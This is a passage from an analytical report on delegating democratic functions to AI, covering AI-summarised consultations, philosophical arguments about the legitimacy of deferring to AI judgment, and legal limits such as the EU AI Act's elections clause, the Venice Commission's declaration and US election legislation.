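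The critics' main example is a 2023 European Union citizens' panel on virtual worlds. Organisers gave participants virtual reality goggles for an online session, which created new obstacles for people less familiar with technology. The panel's final recommendations were friendly to business and called for close cooperation with the private sector. The critics observed the panel themselves but had no comparable panel without goggles, and participants may have favoured such cooperation anyway.

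Ownership is also only a rough guide to control. Google built both the Habermas Machine and the Sensemaker software that summarised Bowling Green's statements, but volunteers in Bowling Green chose the final priorities. A government team built Consult but relies on a language model to do the labelling. Finding out what a company controls means checking each of the five choices separately.

Farrell and Han share the critics' concern about missing organisations and give an example of what such organisations can do. ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota, includes Muslim centres, churches, rural groups and Black barbershops. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. Their leaders, who had been meeting regularly for years, negotiated a way to stay together. The coalition then helped pass major social legislation in 2023,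 when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate.

Although this account relies heavily on ISAIAH's former director, it identifies why the members stayed together. They expected to work with each other again, and an AI mediator does not provide that expectation. A statement about abortion that every member could accept would probably have had very little content. Farrell and Han think that something like the Habermas Machine might still help such a coalition find common purposes.

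### How AI could spread authority

Concentrating authority in a few AI systems makes things worse only if authority was more widely spread before. Sorota points out that modern democracies already depend on deference, because citizens vote every few years while officials, regulators and experts make most decisions. Pollsters choose which questions to ask, media owners choose which issues to cover, and lobbyists have the staff to read a 300-page proposal. AI could weaken each of these advantages.

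Enríquez and colleagues argue that public meetings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and exclude many shift workers, working parents and people who do not speak the main language well. Translation and help with writing would let more of them contribute. Bowling Green's online consultation reached thousands of residents, where a town hall meeting might have drawn a couple of dozen.

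AI can also let the public see more of closed proceedings. Sorota describes a citizens' assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, which used AI to record and analyse its small-group discussions. If members agreed, organisers could share highlights, so outsiders could see more than the final recommendations. Sorota heads research at the office of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and has more reason than most to be hopeful about AI, but the public can check a published recording.

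Party leaders might also lose some control if AI-written statements like Gudiño-Rosero's showed the public how divided their parties were. But he also warns that a personal agent needs a lot of political information about its user, which creates new opportunities for manipulation. Whoever holds that information would have a kind of power that pollsters don't have today.

The arguments that AI disperses authority and that it concentrates authority can both be right, because they mostly concern different choices. AI lets more people contribute, while fewer systems group the contributions and word the summary. Lobbyists can use the same tools as residents, and can afford to use them more. The argument for dispersal is weakest for media owners, because a reader who replaces three newspapers with one chatbot escapes the newspaper owners' influence but depends on one company instead of three.

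A public body could keep most of the benefit of AI by using it to widen participation and letting others challenge the later steps. It could publish the contributions, with personal details removed, so that a newspaper or a tenants' union could produce its own summary. Authority over the result would then depend on whose summary best matched what people wrote.

### Measuring concentration

Market shares are a starting point for measuring concentration. Economists square each supplier's share, add the results, and divide 1 by the total to get the "effective number" of suppliers. If five vendors each summarise a fifth of a country's consultations, the total is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, and the effective number is five. But if four of the vendors use the same underlying model and the fifth uses another, the models' shares are 80% and 20%, the total is 0.68, and the effective number is only about 1.5.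 To calculate this, governments would need to record which model each vendor uses for each of the five choices.

Different models may still make the same mistakes, so measuring shares is not enough. A government could plant 100 known arguments in a set of responses and give that set to several systems. If two systems each miss 20 arguments and their errors are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they miss the same 15, the second system adds little as a check on the first. Human readers should take the same test, because some arguments are hard for anybody to spot.

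When the correct answers are unknown, the level of agreement among AI advisers can help show whether they make the same errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will be on each side in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost always right. If real models split this way much less often, they may share errors, though easy questions or differences in accuracy could also explain the gap. Sasahara and colleagues call the unexplained shortfall a "dissent deficit".

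This matters to any official who checks one chatbot's answer against two others. If each chatbot is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about one time in 1,000. If they always make the same errors, all three will be wrong one time in ten, and in both cases the official will see three matching answers.

Influence on decisions and influence on opinions need separate tests. A ministry could have a second team summarise a sample of its consultations without AI, and record how often that team's summary would have led to a different decision. To measure opinions, researchers could randomly assign people to use one shared model, several different models or none while they learn about an issue, and compare how varied each group's views are afterwards. They would need a much larger sample than Spiro's, and should recruit ordinary voters, who are more likely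 than expert forecasters to believe a chatbot.

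## Would deferring to AI be legitimate if it judged well?

If AI systems judged public questions well, many of the failures described so far would disappear, such as arguments lost in consultations and voters wrongly flagged on the rolls, but some objections to deferring to them would remain. People might still have no justification for the systems' power that they could reasonably accept, no way to understand the systems' decisions, and nobody who had to answer their objections.

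Suppose a city of 100,000 people must set its yearly budget. Residents each write a paragraph about their priorities, and an AI system uses these paragraphs and the city's accounts to write a "consensus budget" that extends two bus routes, closes a branch library and raises the property tax. The council adopts it in a single vote, without debate. Suppose also that the system's budgets leave residents better off than the ones councillors used to write. A nurse who studied at the library in the evenings can't complain that the budget is bad for the city, but there is a dispute about whether she has other grounds for complaint.

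It matters because the city can punish her if she refuses to pay the tax. According to *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007), a government has authority if its commands can create a moral duty to obey. It has legitimacy if the way it produced those commands makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them.

### Judging a budget by its results

On the instrumental view, a procedure is legitimate because of what it achieves. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sets out how this view can lead to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best:

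1. Public decisions can be better or worse by standards that do not depend on how anyone made them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which decisions meet those standards.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power to decide.
4. A society should therefore expect more legitimate decisions if it concentrates authority in their hands.

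Replace "some people" with "the AI system", and the argument supports the city's budget.

The argument is stronger than it may look in the abstract, because bad budgets hurt people. If the old council wasted enough money to run a clinic, the patients who went without treatment had a complaint too, even if the council had debated its budget well. Danaher sees such systems as a threat but grants that they can bring large benefits. For example, they could help an understaffed tax agency find evaders, which would protect public services.

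They might also be fairer. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that limiting officials' discretion protects minorities from unconscious bias. Zarsky also argues that privileged people may prefer human decision-makers because the bias favours them. Danaher does not go that far, since programmers can build biases into software. But if councillors from wealthy districts have spent years protecting their own libraries, the nurse may have had less influence under the old system than its defenders assume.

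### Taking part as equals

On the procedural view, legitimacy depends on how people make a decision. Its supporters point out that citizens disagree about which outcome is best and often can't know in advance, and so look for procedures that are good whatever the result. One example is a procedure that lets the people affected understand the issue and contribute as equals. The city's budget does badly by this standard. The nurse could write a paragraph, but she never heard the case for closing the library and had no chance to answer it.

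Estlund argues that fairness alone cannot explain why democracy matters. If the city picked one of three budgets by lot, everyone would have an equal chance of influencing the result, because nobody could influence it. Hardly anyone would accept this, so people evidently expect a procedure to produce better decisions than chance. The example is a good objection to the idea that equal chances are enough, but it is weaker against someone who values taking part, who could reject the lottery because it ignores everything residents say.

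Danaher prefers a mixed view, in which both procedures and results count. If only results mattered, officials could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever that produced more accurate verdicts. A view that counted only procedures could justify a plainly disastrous decision because the discussion was respectful. The mixed view is the most plausible of the three, but a city that adopts it may have to accept somewhat worse decisions in exchange for participation, and the view does not establish how much quality participation is worth.

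### The expert/boss fallacy

Estlund accepts that some people make better political judgements than others. He denies that this alone gives them a right to rule, and calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor knows more about medicine than a patient does, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. His argument against rule by experts has three steps:

1. Rulers may force people to obey only if they can justify their power in terms acceptable to every reasonable point of view. This excludes people who are crazy or vicious, such as those who think their race should rule others, but includes many who are simply wrong.
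2. Reasonable people can doubt any claim that a particular group knows best.
3. The claim therefore cannot justify the group's power, even if it is true.

For example, even if the pope knows God's will, a government may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

The second step is a conjecture, which Estlund defended in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He wrote that researchers who compare educated voters with others can control for race, class, gender and religion, but some other trait that goes with education might still distort people's judgement. It is enough that a reasonable citizen could suspect such a trait, even if nobody has proved that it exists.

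Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a better reason for having power than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test came very close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The second objection is only partly fair, since the test would permit an undemocratic arrangement that every reasonable person could accept. But the test depends heavily on who counts as reasonable, which Estlund leaves vague. Estlund concedes, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that a majority bosses people too and that some bosses are legitimate.

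*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on Caplan's blog, describes a different answer from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He says the fallacy is to treat expertise as *sufficient* for power, and argues instead that uninformed and irrational voters should not have a vote. That avoids the fallacy, but it doesn't help the city much, because showing that careless councillors should not write the budget does not show that the AI system should.

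Estlund also explains how a less accurate procedure can have authority when a more accurate one does not. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get the answer right. Suppose juries are right in 90% of trials and a machine would be right in 95%. If their errors are independent, the machine will be right in about two thirds of the trials where they disagree. On Estlund's view, a jailer who followed the machine in those trials would still act wrongly. By the same reasoning, a properly debated budget can bind residents even if an AI system would have produced a somewhat better one.

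An AI system has one advantage over an educated elite. Estlund's conjecture concerns comparisons between citizens, and deferring to a machine need not place any citizen above another. But people still chose the standard by which the system's budgets count as good, and the nurse could reasonably ask why they valued an extra bus more than an evening's study. No record of outcomes can settle a question like how much a library is worth. Such doubts might fade on narrow questions where everyone can check the outcomes. If the system forecast tax revenue better than anyone else for 20 years, few reasonable people would object to the council using its forecasts.

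### Blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher who defends deliberative democracy, starts *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) from the fact that political decisions coerce people who have an equal right to help make them. She argues that citizens who impose a law on others must justify it to them and engage with their actual views, however wrong those views seem, whereas scientists can ignore a view they have disproved. Lafont concludes that a system requiring people to defer blindly is incompatible with self-government, even if it treats everyone alike, because they lose their equal part in shaping the law.

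She calls deference politically blind if people have no reason to expect that a decision will match what they would decide themselves with good information and time to reflect. The nurse may know nothing about municipal bonds and still not defer blindly, because she has good reason to trust a councillor who shares her priorities. But if the nurse trusts the AI system only because it makes better decisions than she would, her deference is politically blind, even though she has thought about what to trust.

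Assuming that the system is accurate is therefore not enough, because it could be excellent at writing budgets that are good for the city and still be poor at predicting what the nurse would want on reflection. Today's AI stand-ins are much weaker at predicting individuals than groups. If they improved until they predicted everyone's considered views, deference to a personal AI representative would no longer be blind. Deference to a single budget would still be blind for some residents, because 100,000 people want different things and one document cannot match them all.

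Majority rule has the same problem. Lafont thinks simply expecting people to defer to a majority also demands blind deference, and she wants citizens to have effective, continuing opportunities to influence decisions. The nurse might lose the vote on the library after a debate, but her opponents would have had to address her reasons, and she might have persuaded some of them. The city's procedure gives her no such opportunity, because the council has no reasons of its own for closing the library.

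### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part, though people may formally remain in charge. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits people's ability to participate in and understand decision procedures, and legitimate procedures must allow both.

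He illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. Workers used to shelve similar goods together, so anyone could find a book among the books. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. This wastes less, and everyone understands the purpose, but no worker can find anything without the software. A city might reach the same point gradually if the system started by forecasting bus use, then moved money between departments, and eventually set thousands of linked amounts that nobody in the finance office could reconstruct.

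Residents don't need every technical detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision. Telling them that the system "balances need against cost" is not enough. Publishing the data and the code would not be enough either, because people might not understand them. Danaher calls this problem opacity and distinguishes it from secrecy, which a city can end by disclosure. He thinks it will be hard to make decisions open to this kind of challenge, because companies and agencies guard their algorithms, machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote, and new programs depend on many older ones.

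Few residents can follow an ordinary city budget either, but a journalist or an opposition councillor can ask the finance director why the library lost its funding and check the answer. Danaher would require more, since he thinks an explanation that only trained specialists can follow is insufficient for politics. Read strictly, that would rule out much of what governments already do, including pension forecasts. A more workable requirement is that people who disagree with a decision can find someone able to examine it for them. Germany's constitutional court was stricter about vote counting and wanted citizens to be able to check the essential steps without specialist knowledge.

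Grossi prefers simpler algorithms in high-stakes decisions for a related reason. He argues that a computation cannot be justified to people who cannot replicate it, and that people cannot replicate a language model's computation. He accepts language models for tasks like translation and for frequent, low-stakes decisions.

A decision can be justified even if nobody can replicate the process that produced it. Nobody can replicate what happens in a councillor's brain, yet a councillor can justify closing a library with visitor numbers and repair costs that others can check. An AI-written budget could include the same figures. Grossi's point is stronger when the model's computation is the only evidence. If a model predicts that residents would accept a compromise, and nothing else supports that claim, residents who can't examine the prediction have nothing else to check.

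### A human listener

Even a system that explained itself perfectly might be the wrong sort of participant. In a draft paper, *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) imagines a free, publicly owned chatbot that discusses politics at least as well as people do, and argues that it still could not be a partner in democratic deliberation. Citizens can imagine changing places with each other, and they all have to live under the law they make. The chatbot cannot be punished under that law or suffer from it. Its users can also close it whenever they like, whereas they have to go on sharing a city with their opponents.

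Pressly's argument suggests why the nurse might have a right to a human listener, though he does not present it that way. A councillor who hears her explain what the library means to her and then votes to close it has to face her and pay the same tax. A chatbot could summarise her point more accurately than the councillor would, but nobody would have taken responsibility for overruling her.

The argument applies mainly to those who decide and those who must persuade each other, so it does not show that every listener must be human. An interpreter at a public meeting, for example, may live in another country and still help people deliberate. A human listener can also be useless, as when an official replies with a form letter. The city would therefore owe the nurse an answer to her objection, not just a meeting.

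Pressly also worries that people who get used to patient, well-informed chatbots will lose the skill of arguing with each other and become less tolerant of difficult neighbours. His evidence is indirect, including a study in which students who wrote essays with a language model examined its output less critically. Revel's experiment is evidence against his worry for one kind of use, because participants who prepared with a chatbot had better discussions with other people afterwards. But the experiment covered a single session, and Pressly is worried about habits that form over years.

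### Experts, judges and representatives

Citizens already defer to many people, which is a good comparison for deferring to AI. Objecting only to deference to AI may seem inconsistent, but each kind of deference has its own justification.

Deferring to an AI system differs from deferring to a doctor because patients can refuse treatment or find another doctor, while the nurse cannot opt out of the city's budget. Judges decide cases without the losing party's consent, but they work within laws that others made, publish their reasons and face appeals. A city could set up similar safeguards for an AI system, but the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its decision. Judges can also invent reasons after the fact, though other judges can hold them to those reasons in later cases. The distinction between human and AI judgment is already becoming less clear. In *Introducing the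 “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) notes that judges and legislators now openly acknowledge using AI to draft opinions and shape statutes.

Representatives are the closest comparison, since they decide on other people's behalf and most voters never check their work. Lafont accepts this kind of delegation because voters have some reason to think they share the values of the representatives they choose. The city's councillors are still representatives whom voters can remove. If the councillors have studied the AI's draft and can defend the library closure themselves, the nurse is in much the same position as when civil servants drafted the budget. If they can tell her only that the system chose it, they hold office without doing the part of the job that justified their power.

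### Delegation that citizens can revoke

A more ambitious reply is that people can exercise their autonomy by handing over a decision, as long as they can take it back. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge has argued along these lines about deference in general. Lafont answers that citizens who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy merely because they can later revoke the decision. Choosing freely to defer doesn't give them any more influence over what the dictator decides.

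The example shows that consent is not enough for self-government. It is a weaker argument against limited delegation, because a dictator makes every decision, while the city's system makes only one. Residents would keep their other powers, including debating whether the arrangement was working.

Consent is harder to establish than the reply suggests. If residents approved the system by 60% to 40% in a referendum, the nurse may have been in the 40%. She could dismiss a personal AI representative at any time, but she would need a majority to dismiss the city's. Estlund points out that most people never consented to their government either, so a strict demand for actual consent would rule out the council as well as the AI. He proposes instead that authority can exist where it would be morally wrong to refuse consent. That could cover a fair democratic system, which people need to have just laws.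 It is much harder to argue that the nurse would be wrong to refuse to let software write the budget when a council could do it adequately.

The power to revoke the arrangement also has to work in practice. If the city has dismissed its budget staff and no councillor remembers how to write a budget, voters could formally end it and still depend on it the following year.

### Wider participation

AI could also make politics more participatory. Pressly describes 2024 work in which Hélène Landemore argues that deliberation breaks down in groups of more than a few hundred people, which then have to delegate it to a smaller group. Landemore explores whether AI could help a mass public deliberate online. If 10,000 residents discussed a city's budget in groups of ten, the city would need facilitators for 1,000 groups. Few cities could find that many people, but software could moderate, translate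 and check facts in all the groups at once.

Unequal access to public debate is a serious challenge to the procedural objections to deferring to AI, which often compare AI with an ideal debate. At a real budget meeting, a dozen councillors might speak in front of 30 residents, while a nurse who wanted to attend might be on shift. An online discussion could give her a more equal part than the meeting would.

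But Landemore's case supports using AI to help residents debate the budget, whereas the city in the example used it in a way that let them skip the debate. The city collected paragraphs from thousands of people, none of whom had to answer anyone else. More residents supplied information, but fewer people argued about the decision. Enríquez and colleagues make the same distinction between helping people decide and deciding for them.

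### Accuracy, consent and standing

The objections differ in what it would take to answer them. "Standing" here means a person's position as an equal who may demand reasons, challenge them and help decide.

| Objection to the city's budget | What it concerns | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| It may be worse than the council's own | Accuracy | A better model, and tests that prove it |
| It may not match what a resident would want on reflection | Accuracy about people's views | Better predictions, except where residents disagree |
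| Reasonable residents could reject the case for giving the system power | Consent, in a broad sense | A justification they could accept |
| Residents who voted against the system never agreed to it | Consent | A fair democratic decision to use it, if that can bind the minority |
| Nobody can follow or challenge the decision | Standing | Reasons that critics can check |
| Nobody who lives with the result has answered the nurse | Standing | A debate among people who have to defend their votes |

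Estlund requires a justification that reasonable people could accept, whether or not anyone asks them. He says that the problem isn't exactly a lack of consent, so the label "consent" fits his objection only loosely. Greater accuracy would help meet his requirement only if residents had good grounds for believing that the AI was more accurate.

"Better" can also mean easier to understand. Avery counts transparency, accuracy and accountability among the "easy" problems of AI-made law, because people can at least imagine solving them, and treats legitimacy as the "hard" one. Danaher would object to that division because he thinks being able to understand a decision is part of what makes it legitimate. A system with clear, checkable reasoning would largely meet that requirement, even if it were no more accurate, but it would not address Pressly's objection.

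The city could meet most of these objections by treating the AI's budget as a draft. Councillors would debate closing the library, answer the nurse in public and vote on it separately. They might keep the library open and end up with a slightly worse budget, which a pure instrumentalist would count as a mistake. On a mixed view, the loss could be worth accepting for a library, but hardly for a revenue forecast, because residents have little to gain from debating a forecast and would all suffer from a worse one.

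## What limits on delegation have been enacted or proposed?

Few binding rules limit what public bodies may delegate to AI in elections and public debate. The most detailed law, the European Union's AI Act, has an elections clause that covers systems designed to influence voters. The clause almost certainly leaves out software that checks voter rolls, counts ballots or summarises consultations, although such software caused the problems in West Bengal and Indonesia. Simple safeguards, such as testing the software on a sample of voters before sending any notices, would probably have prevented more harm than any of the legal texts.

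### What the limits restrict

Some limits bar AI from a task altogether. The Australian Electoral Commission, for example, does not use AI for the voter roll or the count. Other limits require a person to make the decision, require evidence before anyone uses a system, or restrict the companies that provide it.

| Limit | What it restricts | Binding? | Who enforces it | Failure it could prevent |
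|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Electoral Commission's exclusions | The task | Only as its own policy | The commission itself | Wrong flags from machine learning, but not from fixed rules |
| Venice Commission's rule on removal from the roll | The degree of delegation | No | Nobody directly | Removals that no official considers |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | The evidence required | Yes, from December 2027 | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | An AI voting guide that keeps recommending the same two parties |
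| German voting-computer judgment | The evidence required | Yes | Federal Constitutional Court | An electronic count that nobody can check |
| Brazil's ban on voting advice | The provider | Yes, but with no specific fine | Superior Electoral Court | Chatbots that leave small parties off their lists |

Even if India had adopted all five of these limits, none would clearly have stopped the flags in West Bengal, because fixed rules produced the flags and officers signed the notices.

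### The AI Act's clause on elections

The AI Act allows the systems it classifies as high-risk, but requires their providers to manage risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. Article 14 also requires providers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias.

Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(b) covers AI systems meant to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum. It excludes systems whose output people do not see directly, such as software that schedules campaign rallies.

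The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set two conditions for a system to fall under point 8(b). Its purpose must be to affect how or whether people vote, and people must be directly exposed to its output. The purpose is the one the provider specifies, including in advertising, regardless of the system's actual effect. A chatbot built to persuade voters is therefore high-risk whether or not it persuades anyone, but point 8(b) does not cover software that mistakenly stops thousands of people from voting.

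| System | Under point 8(b)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Party chatbot that argues for a candidate | Yes | It tries to persuade voters |
| Voting guide that uses AI to recommend a party | Yes | It steers voters' preferences |
| Voting guide with a fixed scoring formula | No | It does not count as an AI system |
| Election authority's neutral chatbot | No | It only informs voters |
| Software that reads and counts ballots | No | It is a technical aid |
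| Software that checks the voter roll | Almost certainly not | It verifies eligibility |
| Tool that summarises a consultation | Almost certainly not | It has no link to an election or referendum |

The draft guidelines address the first five rows directly. The last two are inferences from the two conditions.

### Software that checks the roll

An authority that checks eligibility does not set out to influence the election result, so the first condition would not be met. This is so even though deciding who is on the roll can affect who wins, and the European Commission reads "outcome" broadly enough to include redrawing constituency boundaries.

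*Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, reaches the same conclusion. It recommends that the final guidelines explicitly exclude roll-checking systems because their function is administrative, though it acknowledges that errors could affect participation. This exclusion would make the law clearer but would also confirm a serious gap in its coverage.

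The Act treats courts more strictly. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page of examples, describes a system that sorts incoming claims by type. Such a system can be exempt as a preparatory tool, but it loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation. Software that recommends whether a person may stay on the voter roll performs a very similar task, with at least as much at stake.

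The European Commission could close the gap without a new law, because Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. But adding roll-checking would cover only AI systems. Age tests like West Bengal's would probably still fall outside, since voting guides with fixed formulas are excluded.

Other rules would give European voters some protection. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Annex III has a separate entry for remote biometric identification, which might cover a tool that compares voters' faces.

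### Counting, consultations and chatbots

Excluding ballot counting from point 8(b) is easier to defend. A wrong count can change a result more directly than any chatbot can, but paper ballots and a risk-limiting audit protect against miscounts better than a provider's documentation would.

Consultation tools such as the UK's Consult would not be covered because no vote is involved. An AI mediator that helps citizens write a statement for the booklet voters receive before a referendum would be a harder case. If its purpose is only to inform, it is probably not covered, like the opinion research that the draft guidelines exempt. If the organisers want it to build support for one side, it is covered.

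General-purpose chatbots are excluded if they have "sufficient safeguards", for example if they refuse to give voting advice. The draft does not specify whether a "leaky refusal", one the chatbot abandons when the user asks again, is sufficient. EPD wants the final guidelines, which it expected by the end of 2026, to specify which safeguards are sufficient.

The rule also gives providers a reason to refuse all questions about whom to vote for, because improving the advice would bring a chatbot under the high-risk duties. Refusing protects voters from bad advice but does not help people who would never read a manifesto.

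### When the duties apply

European Union amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by that date has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that launches an AI voting guide in November 2027 could therefore offer it for several elections without meeting the requirements.

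Member states set the penalties, which can include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. The EU's AI Office can also fine the companies it supervises directly.

Election offices that use AI for any purpose already have another duty under Article 4, which is to support their staff's knowledge of AI. The amended version does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. This duty alone is unlikely to prevent much over-reliance, because in the study of nine countries, the people most inclined to trust AI too much were those who knew a little about it.

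### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 5 requires countries that join to protect democratic institutions and processes, including fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely.

According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), people need both agency, the ability to form an opinion and act on it, and influence, the ability to affect decisions made on their behalf. This distinction is useful for judging delegation. A chatbot might strengthen a resident's agency by helping her understand a planning proposal, but she loses influence if the local council's AI summary then omits her objection.

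The treaty covers public authorities and companies that act for them, so unlike point 8(b), it can apply to a vendor that summarises consultations. But each country chooses its own measures. The explanatory report gives cybersecurity and action against misinformation as examples, and a government could adopt both without testing a consultation tool.

The treaty binds only those that join it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) would make the EU a party. Article 5 is a sound basis for more specific rules, but it is too general to have prevented any of the failures described so far.

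### The Venice Commission's declaration

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, has written rules for election authorities. Its *Interpretative Declaration of the Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2024) applies the commission's 2002 election standards to digital technology. The declaration is not legally binding, but courts and election observers can use it as a standard.

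Under the declaration, no one should lose their place on the roll through a decision based solely on automated processing, unless they explicitly consent or a law with suitable safeguards allows it. Voters should also be able to go to an independent body to challenge decisions that an AI system makes or recommends.

West Bengal's flags could fall outside both rules. An officer signed each notice and officials held hearings, so the removals were not solely automated. The software seems to have applied fixed rules, so its flags may not count as AI recommendations either.

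The declaration's requirement for independent audits with public findings is broader because it covers all digital technologies. Of the provisions in these texts, it is the most likely to have helped in West Bengal, where an auditor could have compared a few hundred digitised records with the paper roll and published the error rate before anyone received a notice.

The Venice Commission's declaration sets no deadline for deciding challenges, but the Commission's 2002 standards call for first decisions on election appeals within three to five days. In West Bengal, people had a right of appeal, but it was of little use to most of them because the tribunals did not decide their cases before the election.

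### Legislation in the United States

The U.S. Senate's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025) would require the U.S. Election Assistance Commission to publish voluntary guidelines within 60 days of enactment. The guidelines would cover cybersecurity, false information about voting, and the benefits and risks of using AI to run elections. Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Mark Kelly and Republican Susan Collins introduced the bill in July 2025.

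A Senate committee approved an earlier version of the bill in May 2024, according to NACo's *Senate Rules Committee considers elections and AI legislation* (2024), but that version did not become law. The new bill was still in the same committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*. The new bill also calls for a study of AI in the 2024 elections by 31 July 2026, a date that has now passed.

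Even if Congress passed the bill, no election office would have to follow the guidelines. The bill might also add little, because the Election Assistance Commission already published a guide in 2026.

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993, an older federal law that does not mention AI, could do more to limit harm from faulty software. It requires most states to finish any systematic removal of ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election, with exceptions such as removing voters who have died. The deadline applies whether the software uses machine learning or fixed rules. A similar rule in West Bengal would have left more time for appeals.

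### Arm's length from formal decisions

Some researchers would limit delegation according to where in a democracy people use AI. In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) identify six values that democratic institutions serve, some instrumental (concerned with good results) and others important in themselves. They assess how well language models serve each value and conclude that there are democratic functions a model cannot serve even in principle.

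They would therefore keep language models away from formal democratic decisions. They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, organise and hold leaders to account.

Enríquez and colleagues accept this division and add four principles for AI in public debate:

- **Agency and autonomy:** AI should inform people's choices without manipulating them or secretly limiting their options.
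- **Mutual respect:** It should help opponents discuss an issue civilly without suppressing their disagreement.
- **Equality and inclusiveness:** Everyone should have an equal opportunity to contribute, and no person, group or bot should dominate.
- **Augmentation:** AI should help citizens take part, but should not take over their responsibilities.

They apply the last principle to consensus statements. Software such as Polis supports deliberation by finding agreement among statements people have written, but software that writes the consensus itself, such as the Habermas Machine, risks replacing deliberation.

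Neither proposal is binding, although a council could write the principles into a vendor contract. Both concern public debate and decisions, so they offer little guidance on fixed rules for checking a voter roll.

### A summary that legislators read

Suppose a parliamentary committee receives 20,000 submissions on a housing bill. An AI system summarises them in three pages, and the members read only those pages before choosing witnesses and amending the bill. The members still cast every vote, but the system determines which of the submitted arguments they see.

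It is unclear whether Lazar and Manuali's limit would exclude the summary. It would not if "formal decisions" means only votes, but it would if the term includes everything the committee does to prepare for a vote. The wider reading makes more sense, because an argument that nobody on the committee has read cannot affect the vote. But it would also rule out harmless help, such as translating a submission for a member who cannot read it.

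The same summary in a newspaper would belong to the informal public sphere. The distinction is reasonable because people who write to a committee, unlike newspaper readers, cannot switch to an alternative.

Under the four principles, the summary threatens the members' agency if they do not know what it leaves out, and equality if it under-represents minority views, as language models' summaries often do. Whether it augments the members' work depends on whether they read anything else.

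Enríquez and colleagues suggest safeguards against over-reliance, including human validation and offering several options instead of one. A committee using an AI summary of public submissions could have staff check the summary, commission a second one from a different system, and give members 50 randomly chosen submissions to read. At 300 words each, these would take about an hour. An argument made in 5% of the submissions would have a 92% chance of appearing in the sample, but one made in only 1% would have about a 40% chance, so the sample would not replace a search for rare arguments.

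Enríquez and colleagues call their principles necessary and sufficient for AI that supports democracy. The committee's case casts doubt on whether they are sufficient, because its members could sincerely want the summary to treat everyone equally and still not know how many arguments it had missed. The principles also need an error test.

### Comparing practical safeguards

Public bodies can adopt several safeguards without waiting for new laws:

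| Safeguard | Example of a problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work in parallel | Albania's camera system counted some ballots twice | Staff do the same work again |
| Published error rates | Nobody had tested West Bengal's digitised lists | Someone has to establish the right answers for a sample |
| Appeal before removal | West Bengal's appeals outlasted the election | Some ineligible names stay on the roll longer |
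| Several independent models | One model omits the same argument everywhere | People have to resolve the disagreements |
| Open code | A limit of six relatives flagged 2.4 million voters | Cheats can study the rules too |
| A tested way to stop | Indonesia's website kept showing wrong totals | Staff need regular practice without the system |

A manual process run alongside the software can be limited to a random sample of cases. A random sample of 2,000 people from West Bengal's roll would have included about 340 flagged voters. If each case had taken an hour, including a visit to the voter, one person could have investigated them all in under nine weeks. If 80% of them had turned out to be eligible, the estimated share for all flagged voters would have been accurate to within about four percentage points. The Election Commission of India could then have corrected the software before printing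 millions of notices.

Error rates for particular communities would be even more useful, but measuring them requires larger samples and sensitive data, for example on religion. The EU's 2026 amendments let organisations process such data to detect and correct bias in AI systems if no other data would work, as long as they delete it afterwards. The amendments don't require organisations to do this, so an authority can still choose not to measure these error rates.

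### Appeals before removal

The strongest protection for voters already on the roll would be to keep them on it until an independent body has decided their case, and to let them vote if it has not decided by election day.

This has a drawback. In the earlier example of a million voters, the software correctly flagged 9,000 ineligible people and wrongly flagged 99,000 eligible ones. If officials ran out of time before deciding any of the cases, keeping everyone the software flagged would leave 9,000 ineligible people on the roll, while removing them all would stop 99,000 eligible people from voting.

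An authority could instead let flagged voters cast ballots that officials set aside until they decide each case. This works for a few hundred people, but with West Bengal's 2.7 million, close constituencies might have waited years for a result. Keeping flagged voters on the roll also removes an incentive for mass challenges, because nobody can exclude an opponent's supporters by filing more cases than the tribunals can hear.

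### Independent models and open code

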